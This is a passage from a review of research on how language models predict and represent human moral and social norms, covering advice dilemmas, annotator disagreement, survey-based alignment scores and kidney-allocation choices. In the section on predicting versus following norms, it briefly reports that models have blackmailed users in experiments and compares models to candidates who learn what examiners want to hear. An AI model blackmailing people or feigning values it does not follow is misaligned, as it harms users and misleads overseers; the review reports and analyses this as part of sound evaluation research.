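The study's main weakness is that its models are old and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, is also small. Schröder and colleagues note that larger models less often fail to distinguish opposites such as "good" and "bad". Their results are a good reason not to test models only on published scenarios, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) contrasts these results with those of Lutz and colleagues,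 who found that some models could approximate the distribution of people's answers if the prompts were carefully designed.

### Advice in ordinary conversation

People often ask chatbots what to do about a problem, but rarely ask for a rating from 0 to 9. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 3,023 dilemmas of this kind, though they come from Denmark and not the United States. Listeners sent them to *Sara og Monopolet*, a radio programme in which a panel of usually three guests discusses them. In one, a woman finds out only by asking that her boyfriend goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend. She doesn't want to forbid it, but the secrecy bothers her.

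Each model saw only the dilemma and a request for advice, and could answer however it liked. Other language models then listed every action that the panel and the tested model had suggested, marked each as advised or not advised, and matched the actions that were the same. If A is the number of matched actions on which the two give the same advice, and C is the number on which they give opposite advice, the two scores are

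stated agreement = A / (all the model's actions + all the panel's actions)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C).

Suppose the panel's and the model's answers each include eight actions, five actions match, and the answers agree on four of those five. Stated agreement is 4/16 = 0.25, explicit agreement is 4/5 = 0.80, and the overall score is their average, 0.525.

Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, had the highest overall score at 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521, and Odin-large, from a Danish company, came last with 0.484. Agreement was higher than usual on disputes about sleep, noisy neighbours and shared homes, such as the 5am blender example.

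These scores can't be read as percentages of agreement, because the highest possible overall score is 0.75 if each action can match only one other. Two identical answers would then have a stated agreement of only 0.5. Long answers also do worse, because every suggestion that the panel didn't make lowers stated agreement. The larger Mistral model tended to write long lists of instructions, while the small one gave shorter, vaguer advice. The small model's lead may therefore reflect its style more than its knowledge of Danish norms.

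The panel is also an imperfect standard. Producers choose dilemmas that will entertain, and guests on a popular programme may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues checked individual steps of their method against human annotators, but did not check whether the final scores match people's judgments of how far two answers agree.

### Predicting a norm, noticing it and following it

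*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. Researchers asked models for verdicts on cases in all but one of the papers, and in 52 they compared the answers with a reference standard such as crowd workers' judgments. They asked for reasons in only 33 papers and tested in only three whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

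Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that the test cases already isolate the morally relevant facts. The phrase "singing in church" gives the model the two facts that matter, but someone walking into a building has to notice, among hundreds of other details, that a service is going on before any norm about singing can help. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, at most one of the 69 papers made a model find the morally relevant details itself. The objection applies fully to the 555 scenarios and less to the Danish dilemmas, which contain more detail, although the listener has still decided what to mention.

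Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating people's judgments as the correct answers to moral questions. Reasonable people disagree about many cases, and combining their judgments can produce a contradiction. Suppose three neighbours agree that running a blender at 5am was wrong if it woke somebody and there was no good excuse, and otherwise not wrong. One thinks both conditions hold. Another thinks it woke somebody but there was a good excuse. The third thinks there was no good excuse but nobody woke up. Most of them believe it woke somebody and most believe there was no good excuse, but most also believe it wasn't wrong. Snoswell and colleagues would instead check whether a model's verdicts are within reasonable bounds, supported by adequate reasons and consistent across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

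This second objection has little force against the 555-scenario studies, which only ask what rating Americans would give on average.

The models' accuracy in those studies shows that text contains enough information to predict how Americans will judge hundreds of combinations of behaviour and situation, including strange ones. Because the models have no direct experience of being in a church or at a job interview, their accuracy is evidence against the strongest theories of embodied cognition, which hold that people can learn social norms only through direct experience. But Strimling and colleagues say that their results don't necessarily imply human-like social understanding.

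The results also do not show that a model will follow the norms it can predict. Haggstrom criticises a blog post by three of the researchers for blurring the distinction between predicting norms and following them. He points out that models have blackmailed users in experiments, even though they were almost certainly able to identify blackmail as a breach of social norms. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who draws a comparison with the civil service examinations of imperial China. Candidates had to write convincing essays on Confucian ethics, so the examinations selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they lived by it.

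## Disagreement among annotators and within one country

The 137 people who wrote and labelled Social Chemistry 101 were unrepresentative of the US population. According to Forbes and colleagues, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had lived in the country for ten years or more. Women made up 55%, two-thirds were between 21 and 39, and 63% had no children. Most rules were labelled by only one worker each, so the corpus rarely shows whether another worker would have chosen the same labels.

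### Fifty workers on each of 400 rules

Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to find out how much the labels depend on who gives them. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic of a worker predicts a label when the others are held fixed. They rescaled every characteristic so that one unit is one standard deviation. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

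| Characteristic | Expected agreement with the rule | Expected agreement with the judgment of the action | Cultural pressure | Social judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being a woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living somewhere more urban | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
| Living in a more Democratic state | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
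| Higher income | −0.027 | – | – | – |
| Age | – | – | – | – |
| Social class | – | – | – | – |

Women and city dwellers expected more people to agree. State politics was the only characteristic that predicted how much pressure workers felt (0.023). The researchers measured it by each state's votes in four national elections, not by the worker's own politics, so a conservative in California counts as living in a Democratic state. They also write that women and younger workers chose more favourable social judgments, but the coefficients show no significant effect of gender or age.

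All of these effects are small. Men and women are about two standard deviations apart on the rescaled gender variable. If the coefficient of 0.104 is in points on the five-point agreement scale, women's answers were about a fifth of a point higher than men's.

A regression coefficient compares the averages of groups, so it can't show that the workers mostly agreed with one another. If half the women and half the men thought almost everyone would accept a rule, and the other half of each thought almost nobody would, the effect of gender would be zero even though the disagreement was as large as possible.

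The 400 rules seem to be closer to this case than the small coefficients suggest. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* measured the workers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the workers' guesses about how many people would accept each rule, it was −0.032. Alpha can be misleadingly low when most answers fall into one or two categories, because chance agreement is then already high. Even so, knowing one worker's guess apparently tells you almost nothing about another's.

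### Four ways to handle a split vote

Suppose 100 people judge whether it's okay to ask a partner to stop seeing an ex. 55 say it's okay and 45 say it's wrong. There are four common ways to turn these votes into training data for a model.

The simplest way to combine annotators' judgments is a majority vote. If slightly more than half of 100 people judge an act "okay", it gets the same "okay" label as an act that all 100 accept. Training on this label minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to "okay". This loss is lowest when p is 1, so the model learns to be certain about a question on which people are almost evenly divided.

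Averaging gives a target of 0.55 instead. The training loss becomes

L = −0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.55, where it is 0.69. A model that answered "okay" with 99% confidence would have a loss of 2.08. But on a graded scale, an average can make a split between the two ends look like agreement in the middle.

Predicting the full distribution solves this problem, because the model learns what share of people choose each option. But it doesn't learn which people choose it. If two questions both split 55/45, researchers can't tell from the totals whether the same people said "okay" both times. To find out, they have to model each annotator, which means collecting many answers from each person and recording who gave each one.

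A majority vote makes sense when a question has a right answer and the minority mostly made slips, but many questions only appear to be of this kind. *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) examined the 4,407 common-sense statements mentioned earlier. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed, so a benchmark that marked the statement "true" would count the other nine as wrong.

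### Scruples, a dataset that keeps the votes

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) pairs 32,766 stories from r/AmITheAsshole with 626,714 reader votes on who is in the wrong. Readers can choose the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or say they need more information. In one story, the poster shuts the door on an insurance salesman before he can speak, and a friend calls this rude. All seven voters sided with the poster, but voters disagreed about many other stories.

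The researchers wanted a model to distinguish a divided public from its own ignorance. Most models output one probability per option, and 0.55 for "okay" could mean either that 55% of people would say so, or that everybody agrees and the model is unsure what they think. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of the model so that it outputs a positive number α for each option. The predicted share for option j is

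αⱼ / (α₁ + α₂ + …),

and the total of the α's shows how confident the model is in that prediction. For the partner and the ex, outputs of 55 and 45 mean that the share saying "okay" is probably within about five points of 55%. Outputs of 0.55 and 0.45 give the same predicted share, but mean that the true share is probably near 0% or 100% and the model doesn't know which.

They also compared ways of training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the same stories. The score is cross-entropy, the kind of loss used in the example above, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all five options scores 1.609, and someone who knew exactly how the community would divide on each story would score about 0.735.

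| Training target | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1.043 |
| Averaged votes | 1.027 |
| Every vote as a separate example | 1.045 |
| Vote counts, with the new last layer | 1.027 |

Keeping the votes helped only slightly. Treating every vote as a separate example didn't help at all, and Lourie and colleagues suspect that this was because a few stories with thousands more votes than the rest dominated the training. A bigger problem was that the model was still far from 0.735 whatever it was trained on.

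The median story in Scruples has eight votes, which makes it hard to tell a nearly even split from a clear majority. The standard error of a 55% share is about 18 percentage points with eight votes, compared with about 7 points with 50 votes, as in the 400-rule test. Scruples also doesn't show who the voters are, and their votes aren't fully independent, since people on the forum can read one another's comments before voting.

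### Models on questions that divide people

More recent models still match human judgments least well where people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, with an average of 32 votes each, and asked each of ten models for as many verdicts per dilemma as people had given. They measured the gap between the share of people who found the act acceptable and the share of a model's verdicts that called it acceptable. The gap averaged 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models, and rose to 0.34 for the GPT models on the most divisive dilemmas. If people split 50/50, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gave the same verdict 84% of the time, usually "acceptable".

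Part of this pattern follows from how the gap is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of only 0.05 when 95% of people agree, but 0.45 when 55% do. It can therefore score worse on divisive dilemmas even if it understands them just as well as the others. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in most of the 25 models it tested, using questions about how to behave in everyday situations.

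The models' reasons were also less varied than people's, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. Telling the models to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't improve their alignment with people, but giving them a sample of the values that people raise on the topic improved it by 64%. The models could apparently represent more points of view than they offered unprompted.

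In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) found that models often agreed with the majority of annotators on a set of 500 moral questions, but put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises than the annotators did.

### Annotators from other countries

The Social Chemistry workers' disagreements can't show how people outside the United States would label the rules. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 612 volunteers from around the world judge 300 items from the corpus, chosen partly for being controversial. The volunteers gave their own opinions. They weren't paid, but they saw how their answers compared with those of other people and AI systems. The researchers averaged the answers within each group and correlated the averages with the original labels and with GPT-4's answers.

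| Where volunteers had lived longest | Number of judgments | Correlation with original labels | Correlation with GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

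The ranking fits the idea that the labels reflect the English-speaking world, but the groups differ greatly in size. Each item received about 28 judgments from English-speaking countries and about one from Latin America. An average of 28 judgments is much less noisy than one, so it would correlate better with the labels even if the two regions had identical norms. Group size can't be the only reason for the ranking, since the Baltic group was the smallest in the table and still reached 0.73. The Latin American figures were not statistically significant.

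Volunteers also disagreed with others from their own region. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 among volunteers from English-speaking countries and 0.20 among those from African-Islamic countries, a category that covers many different societies. The 0.51 is far above the −0.032 for the Social Chemistry workers' guesses. The items and scales differ, but people seem to agree more about whether an act is okay than about how many others would say so.

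### Whose answers models resemble

The 2025 study that calculated the workers' alpha also compared the models with different groups of workers. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, what portion of people would probably agree with each of the 400 rules. They then measured how far each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group. Nine models were closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight were closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000.

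The researchers conclude that models align with younger and wealthier adults, but the evidence on income is weak. The other three models, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income group, and none was closest to people earning over $100,000. Only 15 workers were in the $75,000 to $100,000 bracket. Since 50 of the 100 workers labelled each rule, the most common answer in that bracket typically came from seven or eight people.

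The result for age is more consistent, but models may match young workers' answers only slightly better than other workers' answers. In Forbes and colleagues' regression on the same 400 rules, age had no significant effect on expected agreement, so the young workers' answers can't have been very different from everyone else's. The workers were also guessing at public opinion, so a model that matches the young workers' answers may not share their morals.

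A much larger study covers Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, which questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers, from Ghent University, put the survey's questions about values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times in English and kept the most common answer. For a person p, a model m and a question q with R possible answers, alignment is

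A = 1 − |aₚ − aₘ| / R,

where aₚ and aₘ are the two answers. Averaging over the questions gives every respondent a score with each model.

Richer, better educated and less religious people had higher scores. The gap between men and women was only 0.0095. It was 0.0385 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income, and 0.051 between Protestants on one side and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians on the other. The largest gap was between countries, at 0.0896 from Sweden (highest) to Bulgaria (lowest), or about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about homosexuality and gender equality may account for some of the gaps, because most models either support equal rights or decline to answer.

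Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores. That was at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. The researchers also reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. The differences between countries hardly shrank, so Sweden's lead over Bulgaria isn't just a result of having more graduates or fewer believers. But for most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much a respondent resembles a described person. National differences seem to be larger on political and social issues.

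Even with country and all 15 characteristics, the best statistical model explained only 28% to 43% of the variation in how closely individual Europeans agreed with a language model, depending on the language model. The rest is unexplained, although some of it is surely noise in how people answer surveys.

A high alignment score can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The gaps between groups are more informative than the averages. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main gaps.

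### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in June 2026) tests how models choose between two patients who need the same kidney, using scenarios from earlier experiments. In one set of 14 scenarios, the patients differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. The researchers gave each model the whole set 60 times.

People went against the group's majority in 17.3% of their choices, while the models departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of theirs. When one patient was better on every attribute, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models often favoured the patient most people rejected.

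Some models also based their choices on one attribute without weighing it against the others. People generally favoured younger patients, but sometimes chose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

Disagreement between people differs from indecision within one person, so the researchers ran another test that included the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly all the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

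A weakness of comparing the 17.3% with the models' figures is that asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, and one person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or company would query a single system repeatedly, so its spread of answers is what matters in practice. That is a reasonable argument about the effects of using a model, but it doesn't show that the model is more rigid than an individual. The coin-flip result is better evidence of greater rigidity, since each person had the same option.

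People's indecision may not be worth imitating. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people hesitate "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". If so, some people choose a coin flip more to avoid responsibility than because they believe the two patients have equal claims.

Further training made the models choose to flip a coin more often, but mostly in cases where the person had not. The researchers trained four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. When flipping a coin was an option, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% correct, while a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 64%. Over 60% of the trained models' coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases in which the person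 had flipped. Showing models a few of a person's earlier decisions also failed to capture that person's preferences, so modelling individual annotators is still difficult even for a narrow task.

All the models in this study are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They are also little evidence of how transplant doctors decide, because the human participants had no specified medical training.

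### Preserving disagreement or giving one answer

The best argument for preserving disagreement is that so many people use the same few models. A friend who always takes one side of a question that divides the public 55/45 affects only a handful of people, but *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* points out that a model that does so nudges millions of users in the same direction. Those users may never learn that nearly half of the public would have told them the opposite.

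On the other hand, users value consistent answers, and some decisions can't be split, such as which patient gets a donated kidney. A model could reproduce public opinion by telling 55% of users that an act is okay and 45% that it's wrong, but this would be a bad way to respect disagreement, because two people with the same problem could get opposite advice and neither would find out that opinion is divided.

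A model can avoid most of this conflict by describing the disagreement. It can tell every user that a little over half of people would accept the act, give the main reasons on each side, and make a recommendation if the user wants one. This is consistent and doesn't hide the minority view. But the model has to know the split, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. When Nguyen and colleagues treated models' probabilities as the shares of a simulated population, the models' scores for how widely people share each statement correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at best, while scores from different groups of people correlated with each other at about 0.60. Those models date from 2024 or earlier.

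Disagreement about who should get a kidney belongs in the debate over allocation rules. Once a society has settled on rules, patients have good reason to want hospitals to apply them the same way every time. Even a consistent model bypasses that debate if it picks patients by its own unexplained priorities.

Some minority votes are mistakes or prejudices rather than considered views. But a majority can also be wrong through ignorance, as when American annotators who have never heard of a Cambodian New Year custom outvote the one who has. Researchers who build datasets don't have to decide in advance which kind of disagreement they have. If they publish every vote, others can still compute a majority label, and they can also see a 55/45 split that the label "okay" alone would hide.

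## Contested moral issues in the World Values Survey

Countries differ in their average moral judgments, sometimes greatly. To test whether language models capture these differences, researchers have compared the models' answers with two international surveys that ask about acts such as divorce, homosexuality and abortion. The correlations range from negative to about 0.90, partly because the researchers got the answers in different ways. The correlation that most of them report can also be high even if a model doesn't distinguish between countries.

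### The survey questions

In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which began in 2017, people in 55 countries rated 19 acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The acts include stealing and taking bribes, which are crimes nearly everywhere, and divorce, abortion, homosexuality and euthanasia, on which countries disagree. In the Pew Research Center's 2013 Global Attitudes Survey, people in about 40 countries judged eight topics, including gambling, contraception and drinking alcohol, as "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" or "not a moral issue".

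Researchers usually convert the answers to a scale from −1 to 1. For the World Values Survey, an answer x becomes

2(x − 1)/9 − 1,

so 1 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1. They then average the answers within each country, which gives one score per country and topic but hides any disagreement among the people who live there.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of −0.58 across all 19 acts, or about 2.9 on the original 10-point scale. The standard deviation between countries is about 2.1 points for both sex before marriage and homosexuality, but only about half a point for stealing. A model can therefore do well on stealing with very little information about individual countries.

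### Two ways to get a score from a model

One method compares the probabilities of opposed moral phrases. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, took sentences such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is…" and ended each one in two opposite ways, such as "right" and "wrong". The score for this pair is

log [P(right) / P(wrong)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to each ending. If "right" has a probability of 3% and "wrong" has 1%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score means that the model finds the favourable ending likelier. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five pairs of phrases so that the result wouldn't depend on one choice of words.

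This method works on old models that can't follow instructions, but it has several weaknesses. "In Egypt getting a divorce is wrong" could express what Egyptians think or what the writer thinks about Egypt, so the score mixes the model's own judgment with its estimate of a population's. One of the five pairs, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", also seems badly suited to the method, because Ramezani and Xu used only the probability of the last token and both phrases end in the same word. Finally, the scores have no natural unit. Researchers can rescale them to run from −1 to 1, but a difference of 0.2 between two countries doesn't mean the same as it does in the survey.

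The other method is to ask the model for a rating. Ramezani and Xu gave GPT-3 a multiple-choice question about what people in a country believe. In *EvalMORAAL* (2025), Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri used a longer prompt that asked the model to recall the country's norms on the topic, reason about whether the act is acceptable in that culture, and then give a number from −1 to 1. They averaged five answers for each country and topic. This is closer to an estimate of public opinion, although the prompt doesn't mention the survey or ask for an average.

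### Pooled and between-society correlation

Suppose a survey asks people in three societies to rate three acts on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and a model estimates the average ratings. All the figures here are invented.

| Act | Survey: A | Survey: B | Survey: C | Model: A | Model: B | Model: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divorce | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Gambling | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
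| Stealing | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.3 |

The pooled correlation, calculated across all nine combinations of act and society, is high here, at about 0.94, even though the model orders the societies wrongly. Society A is the most accepting of every act and society B the least, but the model rates A and B as equally accepting and C as the most accepting.

The between-society correlation reveals this because it is calculated separately for each act. For divorce, the survey scores differ from their average by 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the model's estimates differ from theirs by −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The products of these paired differences add up to zero (−0.05 + 0.05 + 0), so the correlation is zero. It is also zero for gambling and stealing.

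Compression compares the size of the differences:

compression = spread of the model's estimates / spread of the survey averages,

where "spread" is the standard deviation across societies. For each act here it is √(0.06/0.50), or about 0.35, so the model makes the societies look about a third as different as they are. Eriksson and colleagues, who use both measures for everyday behaviour, point out that a model can get either one right without the other. A model that put the societies in the right order but halved every difference would have a between-society correlation of 1 and a compression of 0.5.

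The pooled correlation is high because the acts differ from one another much more than the societies do. If a model knew the average score for each act and gave every society that same answer, its pooled correlation would be

√(B / (B + W)),

where B is the variance of the acts' averages and W is the average variance between societies for a single act. In the grid, B is 1.5 and W is 0.17, which gives 0.95. Ignoring the societies completely would therefore score slightly better than the model's failed attempt to tell them apart.

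### The first systematic test

Ramezani and Xu were the first to systematically compare English-language models with these surveys. They tested GPT-3, three sizes of GPT-2 and a version of BERT, and report correlations pooled over 1,028 country-topic pairs in the World Values Survey and 312 in the Pew survey.

| GPT-3's pooled correlation | World Values Survey | Pew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed phrases, no country named | 0.35 | 0.34 |
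| Opposed phrases, country named | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice, no country named | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Multiple choice, country named | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Without a country in the prompt, GPT-3 could give only one answer per topic, so the comparison shows how much naming the country helped. It barely helped on the World Values Survey, where most of the 0.41 seems to come from predicting which acts people generally condemn. It helped much more on the Pew survey. Ramezani and Xu checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the Pew results. It could reproduce sentences from the survey's website, but its scores and its ranking of countries differed from the real ones.

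GPT-3 matched a set of moral ratings by English speakers far better, with a correlation of 0.85. About half of those speakers were from North America and Europe. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because they cover acts such as killing people, on which most of the world agrees.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. When the sentence began "People in Egypt believe…" instead of "In Egypt…", GPT-3's pooled correlation on the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The longer wording makes it clearer whose opinion is meant, so a model that had learned about national opinion should have had a higher correlation with it, or at least no lower.

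Compared with the survey, GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people in non-Western and poorer countries find abortion, casual sex and euthanasia, and underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. These errors make countries look more alike. But GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find political violence and wife-beating, which looks more like a stereotype.

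### Training a model on the survey

Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2 on the survey answers, written as sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." They used 100 answers for each country and topic, and held back test data in three ways.

| World Values Survey data held back | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | English speakers' norms after training (0.80 before) |
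| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The gains are large but easy to overrate. When random country-topic pairs are held out, the training data usually includes the same country on other topics and the same topic in other countries, so the model can infer the missing value from both. When whole countries are held out, the model can still learn each topic's average from the remaining 44 countries and apply it to the new ones, which alone could produce most of the 0.76. Holding out topics is a harder test because the model has to predict how people judge an act that was missing from the training data.

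The last column shows that GPT-2's agreement with English speakers' norms fell from 0.80 to about 0.71 as the model improved on the international survey. Training on the Pew survey lowered it to between 0.61 and 0.67. Ramezani and Xu see this as a trade-off between representing many cultures and representing one. The drop may also reflect a small model losing old knowledge while learning a narrow new task. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about today's models.

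### EvalMORAAL and the correlation of 0.90

For EvalMORAAL, Mohammadi and colleagues tested 20 models on all 19 acts in 55 countries, using both scoring methods. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the pooled correlations:

| Model | World Values Survey, phrases | World Values Survey, rating | Pew, rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
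| Gemini Pro | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Every model did better when asked to reason and then give a rating than when tested by comparing phrases, by an average of 0.10 on the World Values Survey and 0.17 on Pew. But o1-mini, although built for reasoning, came last on the World Values Survey.

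The 0.90 is a pooled correlation over 1,045 pairs, so it doesn't directly show that Claude 3 Opus knows how countries differ. But we can estimate how far knowledge of the topics alone could have taken it. The figures from Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues put W, the average variance between countries, at 0.075. They also put the average of the topic scores at −0.576 and the score for divorce at −0.15. If divorce is the most accepted of the 19 acts, every topic's average lies between −1 and −0.15, and the variance of these averages can be at most

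(−0.15 + 0.576) × (−0.576 + 1) = 0.18.

A model that predicted each topic's average exactly, with no differences between countries, would then score at most √(0.18/0.255), or 0.84. The real limit is probably much lower, because the 0.18 figure is correct only if every act sits at one end of the range.

Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro all scored above 0.84, so if the published figures are right, they must know something about which countries are more accepting. We can also put a rough minimum on how much. Let f be the share of the survey's variance that comes from differences between topics, and let ρ be the correlation between the model's and the survey's deviations from each topic's average. Then a pooled correlation r must satisfy

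r² ≤ f + (1 − f)ρ².

With r = 0.90 and f = 0.71, the highest value possible here, ρ must be at least 0.6, much better than the zero in the invented grid. However, ρ gives most weight to the acts on which countries differ most, and sex before marriage and homosexuality alone account for about 30% of the variation between countries. A model could reproduce the pattern for those two and still do very poorly on bribery. Most of the other 17 models scored below 0.84, so their scores could reflect differences between topics alone.

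This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two papers that handle missing answers differently. Mohammadi and colleagues could settle the question by publishing a correlation for each topic.

The data behind the 0.90 may also need checking. The 20 models gave terrorism an average score of −0.91, close to the bottom of the scale, but their average error on terrorism was about 0.50. Both figures can be right only if the average country in the survey scored terrorism at about −0.59 or higher. Terrorism would then be roughly as acceptable as the average of the 19 acts, which is hard to believe.

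### The gap between the West and elsewhere

EvalMORAAL's other main result is that correlations, averaged over all 20 models, were 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. These averages don't show how Claude 3 Opus, whose correlation was 0.90, did in each region. Agreement was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the data available for training may be one reason.

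The researchers seem to have calculated agreement within each region, so the figures mostly reflect how well a model separates the acts people there accept from those they condemn. The gap is not a between-society correlation, so a model could score well in every Western country without capturing how Spain differs from Sweden.

Part of the gap could arise even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. If a model's estimates equal the survey scores plus unrelated errors, the correlation is

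s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the survey scores and e is the typical size of the errors. Suppose e is 0.25 everywhere. In a country that accepts divorce and homosexuality but condemns theft, s might be 0.50, and the correlation would be 0.89. In a country that condemns nearly all of the 19 acts, s might be 0.25, and the correlation would be only 0.71. To separate this effect from real ignorance of non-Western countries, researchers would need to report the average error by region as well as the correlation.

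### Why the same group's other papers found less

In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues used the same two surveys and got much weaker results. They too report pooled correlations, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o reached 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on Pew, while many older or smaller models were near zero or negative.

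The prompt most likely explains why the two papers got different results for GPT-4o. *Exploring Cultural Variations* made a single request for a number, while EvalMORAAL had the model recall the local norms and reason first, then averaged five answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows how much such choices can matter. When one small Mistral model reasoned before answering, its average squared difference from American survey answers was 0.188 if it always produced the most likely next word, but 0.022 if it sampled words at random in proportion to their probability. For comparison, the difference between Germans and Iranians was 0.069.

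The prompt can't explain all the variation in results. *Exploring Cultural Variations* reports a correlation of 0.04 on the World Values Survey for Llama 3.3 70B using the phrase method, while EvalMORAAL reports 0.66 using nearly the same method. Two of the five pairs of phrases differ between the papers, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large gap.

EvalMORAAL also changed how missing answers are counted. *Exploring Cultural Variations* counts them as 0 on the scale from 1 to 10, which is stricter than "never justifiable", while EvalMORAAL counts them as 0 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is neutral. If a fifth of a country's respondents refuse to answer a question about homosexuality, the first method makes the country look more hostile and the second usually makes it look more tolerant. Neither change obviously explains the jump from 0.04 to 0.66, so part of the conflict remains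 unexplained.

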